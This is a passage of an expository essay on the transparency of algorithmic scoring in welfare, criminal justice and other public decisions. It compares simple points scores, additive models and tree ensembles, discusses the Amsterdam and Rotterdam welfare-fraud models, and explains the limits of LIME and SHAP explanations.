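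The BOSCO case supports them, since even the order to release the code did not correct any refusals. Brännström and colleagues make a related point about staff who supervise AI systems. A recruiter may have all the relevant information but no authority to overrule the ranking, while the manager accountable for the decision never looks at the system.

Control doesn't always require knowledge either. A government could ban a system it doesn't understand, or require a person to check every refusal. But correcting a particular fault nearly always requires somebody to find it first. So a law that grants access should probably also say what the person with access may do next. *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems* (2023) takes up Ananny and Crawford's suggestion that the limits of transparency can be openings, and proposes accounts of public systems that are relevant and useful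 to different groups.

### Asking what each role can find out

Brännström and colleagues define transparency as people in a role being able to get answers to the questions they are entitled to ask. They try to specify precisely whom a system is transparent to by recording what those people know about how it is built and which values they can read as it runs. They compare the first to a manual and the second to live gauges. People need the manual to interpret the gauges, but it doesn't contain the current readings.

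The researchers tested this on the municipality's recruitment process, using documents and more than ten hours of interviews. They listed 24 questions for five roles: candidate, recruiter, hiring manager, personnel manager and the person who assesses appeals. They rated each question as answerable, partly answerable or blocked, first for the existing process and then for three ways of adopting the tool. In the most limited, the tool only collects applications and removes applicants who don't meet a mandatory requirement. In the second, its scores replace those of the recruiter and manager, who still meet to choose a shortlist. In the most extensive, there is no meeting, and only candidates who score above a cut-off are interviewed.

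| Question | Before the tool | Tool collects applications | Tool scores, staff choose | Tool scores and cuts the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter: does this candidate meet the criteria? | Answerable | Answerable | Partly | Blocked for those cut, partly for the rest |
| Appeals assessor: what was the decision based on? | Answerable by asking others | Answerable by asking others | Partly | Partly |
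| Appeals assessor: do the logs show that staff followed the procedure? | Blocked | Blocked | Partly | Partly |

The software is the same in all three versions, so nobody could have predicted these differences by inspecting the tool alone. When the tool does the scoring, it becomes harder to say what a decision was based on but easier to check the procedure, because the tool leaves records, whereas the old meetings left almost none.

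One of the researchers' hypothetical cases shows how the gaps affect an appeal. A rejected candidate gave hostile answers to two early questions and received zero for both. The later answers were highly competent, but all of them scored low. The software scores each answer separately, so a bad start should not affect the rest, but a human evaluator takes earlier answers into account. If the assessor had known that a person scored this candidate, they would have had an obvious explanation to investigate. Because the results didn't show who or what had done the scoring, the assessor could see that something was odd but couldn't find out why. The candidate was in a worse position, having probably imagined a single interviewer who followed the whole conversation.

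After the assessment, the municipality began to log its informal decisions and required the provider to disclose which candidates people had scored. Each change improved the answers to several questions, which is good evidence that the method helps identify useful repairs. But the evidence comes from one organisation, and the three versions were plans when the researchers rated them. Brännström also co-owns the firm that the municipality paid for the assessment, although the firm received nothing for the research.

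This approach handles some questions that Creel's three kinds miss, such as whether an organisation applied its criteria consistently over many cases. But it takes the list of questions as given. A claimant who asks why an earlier overpayment should count for 3 points may be told that claimants are entitled to know the points but not the reasons for them. The system would then count as transparent to claimants under Brännström and colleagues' method. Whether the office owes them an answer is a question for law and politics, and Loi and colleagues would say it owes one to the public as a whole.

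## Why a simple scoring model can be understood in advance

A claimant who has the benefit office's complete table can work out the office's decision before sending in the form. A journalist or a judge can use the same table to do this for anyone. A rule that allows this is understandable in advance. As a score grows longer, it keeps some of the properties that make the benefit score easy to understand but soon loses others.

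### The arithmetic of the benefit score

A scoring model has the general form

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the answers about a case, each 1 for yes and 0 for no, and w₁ to wₙ are the points, or weights, for each answer. The benefit office's weights are 2 (change of address), 2 (late income report), 1 (two or more employers), 3 (earlier overpayment) and 1 (missing documents), and its threshold is 5.

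The table below sorts the 32 possible combinations of answers, or profiles, by their score.

| Score | Number of profiles | Illustrative risk of a wrong payment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2% | Pay |
| 1 | 2 | 0.7% | Pay |
| 2 | 3 | 1.8% | Pay |
| 3 | 5 | 4.7% | Pay |
| 4 | 5 | 12% | Pay |
| 5 | 5 | 27% | Review |
| 6 | 5 | 50% | Review |
| 7 | 3 | 73% | Review |
| 8 | 2 | 88% | Review |
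| 9 | 1 | 95% | Review |

Sixteen profiles lead to payment and 16 to a review. The split is even because the weights add up to 9. If someone swaps every yes and no on a form, the old and new scores add up to 9, so exactly one of them reaches 5. The office will still review far fewer than half of its claims if most claimants have only one or two of the features.

The table also translates into a two-sentence policy that covers all 32 profiles. The office reviews people with an earlier overpayment if they have moved, or reported late, or have both a second employer and a missing document. It reviews everyone else only if they have moved, reported late, and have a second employer or a missing document.

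The risks in the table come from an illustrative formula:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(6 − score))

The formula turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, and the 6 sets the score at which the risk is 50%. A real office would have to check these risks against results. The score would be calibrated if about 27% of the claims that scored 5 turned out to be wrong payments, and the rates for the other scores also matched their predicted risks.

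Each extra point multiplies the odds of a wrong payment by about 2.7 whatever the claim's starting score, but the increase in risk depends on that score. An earlier overpayment raises the risk from 0.2% to 4.7% for a claimant with no other points, and from 4.7% to 50% for a claimant who already has 3 points. Anyone asking what a feature does therefore has to specify whether they mean its effect on the score, the risk or the decision.

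Doctors have used scores like this for decades. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) gives the example of CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of a stroke. It adds 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and 2 points for a previous stroke. The estimated risk rises from 1.9% at 0 points to 18.2% at 6. A panel of experts chose the features and the points.

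### Few inputs, whole numbers and additivity

The benefit score is easy to understand because it has few inputs, its weights are whole numbers, and it is additive. Additivity means that each feature changes the score by the same amount whatever the other answers are, so a missing document always adds 1 point.

Without additivity, a late report might count for 2 points if the claimant had one employer and 0 if the claimant had two. Nobody could state its effect on the score without knowing the number of employers. If every feature could depend on all the others, the office might need a separate line for each of the 32 profiles.

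Five yes-or-no features give 32 possible profiles, which a person could read through, but 30 features give 1,073,741,824, which would take 34 years to read at one per second. An additive score with 30 features still has only 30 weights. A claimant can look up how much a missing document adds to the score, see that it can never lower the score, and know that both facts hold for every profile.

A feature always adds the same number of points, but whether it changes the decision depends on how close the other answers bring the total to the threshold. A missing document changes the office's decision only if the other answers total exactly 4, which happens in 2 of their 16 combinations. An earlier overpayment changes it in 10 of the 16. A claimant who knows their other answers can quickly calculate whether either feature would change the decision.

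Having few inputs also helps because people can keep the whole rule in mind, but the apartment-price experiments showed that this advantage fades quickly as inputs are added. Someone can calculate a 30-line score with pencil and paper, but few people could summarize its policy in two sentences.

Whole-number weights matter least for understanding. Anyone who can follow a score with a weight of 2 can follow one with a weight of 1.9, though the addition takes longer. But rounding can change decisions. If the exact weights for a change of address and an earlier overpayment were 1.9 and 2.9, a claimant with both would score 4.8 and be paid, but with the weights rounded to 2 and 3, the same claimant would score 5 and have to wait.

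### Learning the points from old cases

Many organisations build a short scoring model by fitting decimal weights to data and then rounding them. Rounding can seriously distort the score. Three features with weights of 0.4 each together add 1.2 points, but rounding each weight to the nearest whole number reduces their contribution to zero.

Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, looks for the best whole-number weights directly. It tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

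average of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ × sᵢ)) + C × (number of features used)

For each old case i, yᵢ is +1 if the payment turned out to be wrong and −1 if it was sound. sᵢ is the score plus a constant, which would be −6 for the benefit office. The first part gives the model a larger penalty the less probability it assigned to what happened. A claim with 5 points has an estimated risk of 27%, so it adds a penalty of 1.31 if the payment was wrong and 0.31 if it was sound. A claim with 9 points that proves sound adds 3.05, because the model had estimated a high risk that the payment was wrong.

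The second part keeps the table short. A feature gets a line only if it reduces the average penalty by more than C, a number the user chooses. Users can also add their own requirements, such as a maximum of five features or a rule that one feature can be included only if another is.

The search is hard because there are many possible tables. If each feature can have any whole number of points from −5 to 5, there are 161,051 tables with five features and more than 10³¹ with 30. RiskSLIM avoids trying them all by splitting them into groups and calculating a lower bound on the penalty of the tables in each group. If that bound is above the penalty of the best table found so far, the program discards the group. When no remaining group could contain a better table, the program has proved that its table is the best one.

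In a test with 50,000 artificial cases and 20 features, RiskSLIM came within 10% of the best possible result after 9 minutes and found the best table after 234 minutes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods and found more generally that methods that explicitly search for short models take significantly longer to train.

The proof of optimality is useful even when the score is poor. If the best possible five-line table misses too many wrong payments, the office knows that five lines are too few and that a better search would not help. But the proof applies only to the old cases and the features the office supplied, so it can't show that the score will work on next year's claims.

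*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) presents a RiskSLIM score that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. Four features add a point each, including at least two earlier arrests and release between the ages of 18 and 24. Release at 40 or older subtracts a point. The estimated risk rises from 11.9% at −1 point to 95.3% at 4. A 20-year-old with two earlier arrests and no other listed feature has 2 points and an estimated risk of 73%, while a 45-year-old with the same record has 0 points and an estimated risk of 27%.

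### From points to curves

A points score treats a report that arrives one day late like one that arrives three months late. A generalised additive model can do better, because it replaces each weight with a curve:

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The curve for lateness might stay at 0 for the first three days, climb to 2 points after a month and then level off. The model is still additive, because a given number of days late adds the same number of points whatever the other answers are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains that scoring systems are a special case of linear models, which are a special case of additive models.

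The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a popular way to learn such curves. It starts with flat curves, fits a very small decision tree to their errors using only one feature, adds a little of the tree's correction to that feature's curve, and moves on to the next feature. After many rounds, the model may contain thousands of trees. But each tree uses a single feature, so the software can add up all the trees for a feature such as lateness and draw the result as one curve. This makes an EBM much easier to read than an ordinary ensemble of trees.

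A person usually can't simulate an EBM in their head as they can a five-line score, because they would have to add up 15 curves. They can still read the chart for each feature to find out in advance how that feature affects the model's output.

Purely additive models can't represent some patterns. For example, a wrong payment might be likely when a claimant declares rent but no landlord, or a landlord but no rent, and unlikely when the two answers agree. An additive model can catch the first two groups only if each answer alone is worth enough points to reach the review threshold. A claimant who declares both then scores even higher and is sent to review, although a wrong payment is unlikely. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when combinations of many features dominate the data.

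One remedy is to add a feature for "rent and landlord answers don't match", but someone has to think of it. Another is to let the software learn terms for pairs of features. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), such pairs can improve accuracy substantially while keeping the model interpretable. Whether the model stays interpretable depends on the number of pairs. Thirty features form 435 pairs, and understanding the effect of one feature may require reading 29 extra charts.

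### COMPAS and a score with two features

Whether an office should accept these restrictions depends partly on how much they reduce accuracy. The best-known evidence concerns COMPAS, the commercial risk score for defendants. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* reports that COMPAS uses 137 questions as input, including whether the defendant's parents were ever in jail or prison. It produces a score from 1 to 10, where 1–4 counts as low risk, 5–7 as medium and 8–10 as high.

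Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a simple linear model with two features, the defendant's age and number of earlier convictions, was nearly equivalent to COMPAS. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* points out that the simple model also matched COMPAS in its bias.

In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant, the company behind COMPAS, called the figure of 137 inputs highly misleading because most of those items measure a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. It also criticised the lack of an independent validation sample. The objection about inputs is fair, but it makes COMPAS look more like a short score and does not show that complexity improves its predictions.

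A stronger reason for caution is that nobody predicts reoffending very well from these data. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* gives COMPAS's accuracy as 65%, compared with 62% for online participants who read short descriptions of defendants. If the available facts are only weakly related to reoffending, a complex model has few patterns to find, and a simple one will do almost as well. The comparison therefore supports using a short score for this task, but it is only weak evidence about tasks with richer data.

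### Whether simpler models are less accurate

Rudin argues that a model need not sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable, particularly when the features in the data already have a clear meaning. One example is a simple model for the Florida defendants in the COMPAS data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

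Rudin also draws on a team's experience predicting failures in New York's power grid. Different algorithms varied by at most 1% in performance on the same data. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find mistakes in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more. Comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset doesn't measure this benefit.

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from the fact that limited data is rarely enough to identify one best model. Many models that work differently may have nearly the same accuracy, and Rudin calls them the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This is a reason to hope for an accurate short score, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a given task. Rudin presents the argument as a conjecture about what happens often.

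*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) supports much of this. It compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets, using 68,500 model runs, and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

Newer models have made the comparison less favourable. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network that its developers train on a great many tables in advance. It receives labelled examples from a new table as input and predicts the remaining cases without further training. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared such models with older ones on four collections of classification datasets. Their results include these average accuracies:

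| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2, a foundation model | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| CatBoost, an ensemble of trees | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| EBM | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

EBMs perform close to the tree ensemble on three of the four collections, consistent with the findings of Kruschel and colleagues. They trail the foundation model by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points, while logistic regression, which is additive and has one weight per feature, trails the foundation model by 6 to 11 points. Eisenberg and colleagues limited the training data to 1,600 cases per dataset, so an office with millions of records might see different gaps.

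A leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026) covers 99 methods and 51 datasets and looks harsher. It uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a 400-point lead means an expected win on 91% of datasets. The best foundation model has 1,957 points, tuned ensembles of XGBoost (another tree method) 1,359, EBMs 1,254 and linear models 988. An EBM should therefore beat XGBoost on about 35% of datasets and the best foundation model on fewer than 2%. But Elo measures how often a method wins, not by how much, and an office would care more about the margin.

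Averages also hide large differences between tasks. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On another, they scored 0.358 and 0.974. An office can reliably learn how much accuracy it would lose by using a simple score only by building a good one and testing it on its own cases. Rudin proposes a similar legal duty, under which organisations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

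Whether a simple model is acceptable also depends on how its mistakes affect people. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) studied the allocation of kidneys from deceased donors. Its system used interpretable rules for 93.5% of the organs, and the average cost of its decisions was 9.1% higher than with XGBoost alone. Most of the increase came from the less certain cases. In a benefit office, where a mistaken flag may mean only a short wait, a similar increase might be reasonable in exchange for a rule that everyone can check, but it is much harder to accept when allocating kidneys.

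Eisenberg and colleagues offer a compromise that is on average only 1.1 points less accurate than the foundation model. For each new case, the foundation model selects up to 400 similar past cases, and the software uses them to adjust a general set of weights. After the decision, the person affected can see exactly how the weighted features add up to the score. But they could not have worked out the score beforehand, because the weights change from case to case. A feature that adds nothing to the score may still have influenced which past cases the model selected.

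### A simple score can still be secret

COMPAS shows that a model can be simple without anyone outside the company that owns it understanding it. Rudin calls it a black box because it is proprietary rather than complicated. Experts designed it without a standard machine learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could interpret the model if the company published it.

Keeping a simple model secret removes the practical benefits of its simplicity. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but many may not know this. A judge who could see the list of features would notice at once that the seriousness of the crime was missing, and would not assume that the score already included it.

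Secrecy also hides clerical errors. If staff enter each answer wrongly 1% of the time, a form with 130 answers has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, and a form with five has a 5% chance. A mistake wouldn't change the risk score if COMPAS doesn't use that item to calculate it, but the defendant can't tell which items those are.

Organisations often defend secrecy by saying that people would game a published score. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should reward real improvement. The benefit office's line about late reports does this, since a claimant who reports on time to avoid 2 points does what the office wants. But the line about addresses, which adds 2 points for moving, would give claimants a reason not to mention a move if it were published, and the office's records would become less accurate.

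### What a readable score leaves unsettled

People can fully understand how a score is calculated and still have good reason to reject it. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published one of the first scores for predicting whether prisoners would violate parole. Rudin recounts that it gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Any reader could see how those features affected the score, but that didn't justify making an immigrant less likely to get parole.

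A learned weight also needs a justification, because it reflects correlations in the old cases and depends on the other features in the model. If people who report late nearly always have an earlier overpayment, the software may give most of the points to either feature with little change in accuracy. Claimants might think "3 points for an earlier overpayment" measures how much that overpayment matters, when another table that is about as accurate would give it 1.

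A short scoring table does not correct skewed data. RiskSLIM's recidivism score uses arrests both as features and as the outcome to predict, so skewed arrest records affect it just as they affect COMPAS. But because the score is short, a reader can see that it uses arrests and raise this objection before a court uses it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a readable model called Smart Check in a real welfare office. The model was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved an investigation, a choice that caseworkers had made until then. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, published in June 2025, gives a detailed account based on the city's code, documents and test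 results.

Amsterdam's Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine with 15 features, compared with the 315 inputs that Lighthouse Reports (2023) had found in Rotterdam's welfare model. None of the 15 explicitly referred to gender or ethnic background. An application with a risk score above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. The city promised in the Dutch government's register of algorithms that the software would show which data had led to a flag.

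The city trained the model on past investigations, in which more than half of the applications counted as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7%. The city admitted that the label "worth investigating" was open to subjective interpretation, so the model could have learned the caseworkers' prejudices along with their skill.

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts check the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be flagged wrongly, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Whether this counts as bias depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

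| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not merit investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three measures show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows one for Dutch applicants. If the groups differ in how many applications really merit investigation, no adjustment can equalise all these measures at once. The city chose to equalise the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

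Nobody could have read these percentages off the model's 15 curves, because they also depend on how common each characteristic is in each group. The same is true of the benefit score. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 claimants, all with sound claims and 3 points. If 100 people in one group and 300 in the other moved house last year, the table will send 100 and 300 of them to a needless review. The published points are the same for every claimant, so the difference comes entirely from how many people in each group moved.

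To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the reverse for applications not worth investigating. On the earlier applications, the retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

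From June to August 2023 the city used the retrained model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The number of investigations mostly went up, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process. In late November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the project.

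Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was probably too low, because the training data contained far more suspicious cases than the real applications did. A rough calculation supports this. If half of the training cases and 7% of real applications merited investigation, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real risk of about 9%. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction, and Lighthouse Reports found no clear cause.

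Smart Check's readability did not prevent any of these problems, but a neural network trained on the same cases could have had them too, so the additive model is not to blame. The city found them by testing the model's results for each group and comparing its predictions with investigators' findings. But the city's records had gaps. When it repeated parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test cases, and some of the new figures differed from the published ones.

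## Why a complex learned model cannot be understood in advance

A missing document adds 1 point to every claim's score, so anyone who has the benefit office's table can look up its effect. Most learned models have no such table, and even a model made of two small decision trees can lack one.

### A model with two trees

Suppose the office replaces its score with the trees below. Each claim follows one path through each tree and receives the points at the end of that path. The office reviews claims with a total of at least 4.

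| Tree | Path | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayment tree | Earlier overpayment, income late | 4 |
| Overpayment tree | Earlier overpayment, income on time | 1 |
| Overpayment tree | No overpayment, two or more employers | 2 |
| Overpayment tree | No overpayment, one employer | 0 |
| Address tree | Moved, two or more employers | 0 |
| Address tree | Moved, one employer | 3 |
| Address tree | Not moved, income late | 2 |
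| Address tree | Not moved, income on time | 1 |

A single claim is easy to trace. A claimant who reported late and has none of the other features gets 0 points from the overpayment tree and 2 from the address tree, so the office pays. If this claimant takes a second job, the total rises to 4 and the claim goes to review. But a claimant who has moved and had an earlier overpayment starts with 4 points, and a second job lowers the total to 1, so the office pays without a review.

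The number of points that a second employer adds therefore depends on two other answers:

| | Not moved | Moved |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier overpayment | +2 | −1 |
| Earlier overpayment | 0 | −3 |

This dependence is called an interaction. A second employer lowers the score by an average of half a point across all 16 profiles, but it does not lower any actual claimant's score by that amount.

A patient reader could still write out the 16 profiles and know in advance how the office will treat everyone. This stops working as models grow. In a tree that makes five tests in a row, the effect of one answer can depend on the other four, and 30 inputs form 142,506 groups of five.

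Neural networks produce interactions by stacking layers. In the earlier case of claimants who declare rent but no landlord, or a landlord but no rent, one unit might switch on when a claimant declares either or both, and add 3 points. Another might switch on only when the claimant declares both, and subtract 3. Together they add 3 points when the claimant declares only one, and nothing otherwise. A unit in the next layer can respond to this mismatch combined with a late report, and later layers can add further conditions. In a real network, nobody has assigned these meanings to the units, and most units respond by degrees instead of switching on or off.

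### Rules with no short description

A large model may still follow a short rule. For example, the thousands of trees in an explainable boosting machine add up to one curve per feature. But most possible rules have no short description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than rules. With 30 yes-or-no features, a complete list of decisions needs more than a billion binary digits, one for each possible profile. Whatever language the descriptions are written in, fewer than one in a thousand of the possible rules have a description at least 11 digits shorter than the full list.

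Learned models are not random picks from these rules. Real data contain patterns that a model can use, and a file of a million weights is already much shorter than a list of a billion decisions. But *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that the simplest error-free explanation of a model is exactly as complex as the model itself, so any simpler explanation is wrong for some input. Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs.

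This follows almost directly from the definition. No general method exists for calculating that shortest length, so an office can't use the theorem to find out whether its own model has a good summary. The theorem also does not rule out a short explanation that is wrong only once in a million claims, which might satisfy an auditor but not the claimant whose claim it gets wrong.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

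Rotterdam used a much larger tree model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate between 2017 and 2021. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, recounts how Lighthouse Reports obtained the model after nearly two years of requests and negotiations. The model took 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It passed them through 500 trees of up to nine questions each and combined the results into a risk score between 0 and 1. The city ranked its roughly 30,000 recipients by this score and investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Some had to hand over bank statements, and investigators entered the homes of others.

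The reporters got the training code, the list of variables and eventually the model file, which contained the whole learned rule in a form that a computer could execute. Rotterdam refused to release the training data, but accidentally included it in the code of a web page of charts. The reporters could have reproduced one recipient's score by hand by answering at most 4,500 questions and adding up 500 numbers. This would not have told them what the score would be if the recipient were ten years older, because an older person would take different paths through many of the trees.

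The file was more useful for experiments. To isolate the effect of gender, Braun and colleagues made two copies of the training data, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, and scored both. In the original data, women scored on average 0.01 higher than men. In the altered copies the gap was almost 0.02, so other characteristics associated with being a woman must have partly offset the penalty for being a woman. The penalty was larger for people without children (0.022) than for people with children (0.018).

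These figures, like the half point for a second employer, are averages, and the effect on one person may be larger, smaller or reversed. With the file, the reporters could check the effect on any individual they chose, but not on every possible recipient. The 315 inputs form 49,455 pairs and more than 5 million groups of three. Even if each input had only two values, there would be more than 10⁹⁴ possible profiles.

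Braun and colleagues therefore built a few typical profiles from characteristics that individually raised the score, guided by interviews with recipients who had been investigated. When they gave everyone in the data the characteristics of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they gave everyone those of a single Dutch man. This is strong evidence about those two profiles, but the method can miss characteristics that raise the score only slightly on their own and much more in combination. In the two-tree model, an earlier overpayment and a late report each add only 1 point to an otherwise empty claim, but together they add 5.

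The reporters also faced practical obstacles. More than 130 rules tied inputs to one another, so they could not make someone a parent without also giving them at least one child. They tested values such as 10, 100 and 1,000 for the number of days someone had lived at their current address, but a tree might have a cut-off anywhere between those values.

The reporters could not answer some questions from the file. They did not have the results of past investigations, so they couldn't compare how often the model wrongly flagged men and women. One input recorded the recipient's language as a number, and many people had the code 0, which made them overrepresented among the high-risk cases. Rotterdam admitted that it did not know what the 0 meant. Because the city retrained the model every year, the findings apply to the version it used in 2020 and 2021.

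### Explaining one decision with LIME

A recipient facing a home visit is likely to ask what mattered in their case. Post-hoc explanations are meant to answer this using a separate method, without changing the model. LIME, the method in Creel's flu example, makes similar cases by altering many copies of the original, then runs them through the model. It fits a short additive model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and shows the few features with the largest weights in that model.

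A simplified version of LIME could change one answer at a time for the claimant who only reported late and has 2 points. An earlier overpayment would add 4 points, a second employer 2, and a change of address 1. These figures are correct, but a claimant who added the last two to predict the effect of taking a second job and moving house would expect a total of 5 points and a review. The model gives a total of 2 points, and the office pays. LIME's actual weights would be a compromise across many altered copies of the case, but no additive list can reproduce this interaction between the two changes.

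Creel counts this as functional transparency about one decision. Creel argues that a record of every calculation inside the diagnostic system would be useless to a doctor, while a list of three symptoms can expose a strange correlation, such as toe injuries helping to predict short-sightedness. Creel is less consistent about whether LIME's simple model helps to detect problems in the original system, writing first that it "would not be of much use" for this and soon afterwards that it would be useful for detecting some of them.

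Both can be true if someone uses the explanation to form suspicions and then checks them against the model. "Partial" functional transparency is a fair description provided the claimant learns how far the explanation extends. The late reporter's list is reliable for one change but fails for two, and a reader cannot tell this from the list.

### What SHAP measures

Another popular method, SHAP, gives each feature a share of the difference between a person's score and the average score. A feature's share is the average shift in the expected score when the person's answer for that feature is learned, taken over every order in which the answers could be learned.

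For a claimant with an earlier overpayment, two employers and no change of address, SHAP gives the second employer −0.125 points when the comparison weights all 16 profiles equally. Yet neither tree checks employers on this claimant's path, so giving up one of the jobs would not change the score. The SHAP value is not zero because employers affect the scores of other people in the comparison. LIME's one-change version would correctly give 0. The two methods disagree because they measure different things, and a claimant who receives a single list of numbers can't tell what the numbers measure.

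*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about all feature attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the output and the average output, and linear if, in an additive model, it gives each feature the number that feature would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the effects of small changes on the way from a reference case to the actual one.

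A model with one input shows why such methods can fail. Suppose the score depends only on how many days late a report arrived. The average score is 2, and a claimant who was 10 days late scores 3. Completeness requires the method to attribute the difference of +1 to lateness. The attribution would be +1 whether the score was rising or falling at 10 days, so the claimant can't learn from it whether reporting a day earlier would have helped. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for rich classes of models, including reasonably large neural networks, one can always keep the model's behaviour near a case fixed and change it elsewhere so that the attribution takes any chosen value.

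A person who sees only the attribution therefore can't be sure of doing better than guessing whether a feature raises or lowers the output for similar inputs. This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for the models people actually train. To test this, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. LIME and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method tested was about as good as guessing.

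The theorem does not cover LIME, and it does not apply to linear models, where the attributions do identify each feature's effect. The behaviour of a complex model can still be investigated. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times on altered cases, which is essentially what Braun and colleagues did with Rotterdam's file. This requires access to the model and a separate set of runs for each question.

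### Later results on explanations

Correlated features can also make rankings of feature importance unstable. A bank might retrain the same credit model with different random seeds and find that income is the top factor about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio the other half. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are correlated, no ranking can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

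Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting a tie where the order keeps changing. That gives a fair picture of what the data can support, but the bank uses only one of those models to judge an applicant, and in that model income may count for more than a feature reported as tied with it. They also misdescribe the earlier theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist. SHAP has both, and the theorem shows that this can make it uninformative.

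*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. In the two-tree model, one could report points for "earlier overpayment and late report" as a unit. Choosing the groups is difficult because there are so many possible ones.

An attribution can also describe the model correctly but mislead people about the world. Suppose the office records how late each report arrived, and postal delays account for part of the lateness. A good model subtracts the postal delay to estimate how late the claimant posted the report. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls an input like the postal delay a suppressor variable and lists LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients among the methods that give it importance. Postal delays have no connection with wrong payments, but a reader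 of the explanation could easily conclude that they do.

Organisations can exploit these methods to hide bias. *Exploring happiness factors with explainable ensemble learning in a global pandemic*, which itself uses SHAP, repeats a warning by Slack and colleagues that people can misuse it in this way. The methods are vulnerable because their altered cases often combine answers that no real person would give. A dishonest office could program its system to recognise such combinations and score them by a harmless rule, while scoring real claims by nationality. The explanation would then describe the harmless rule.

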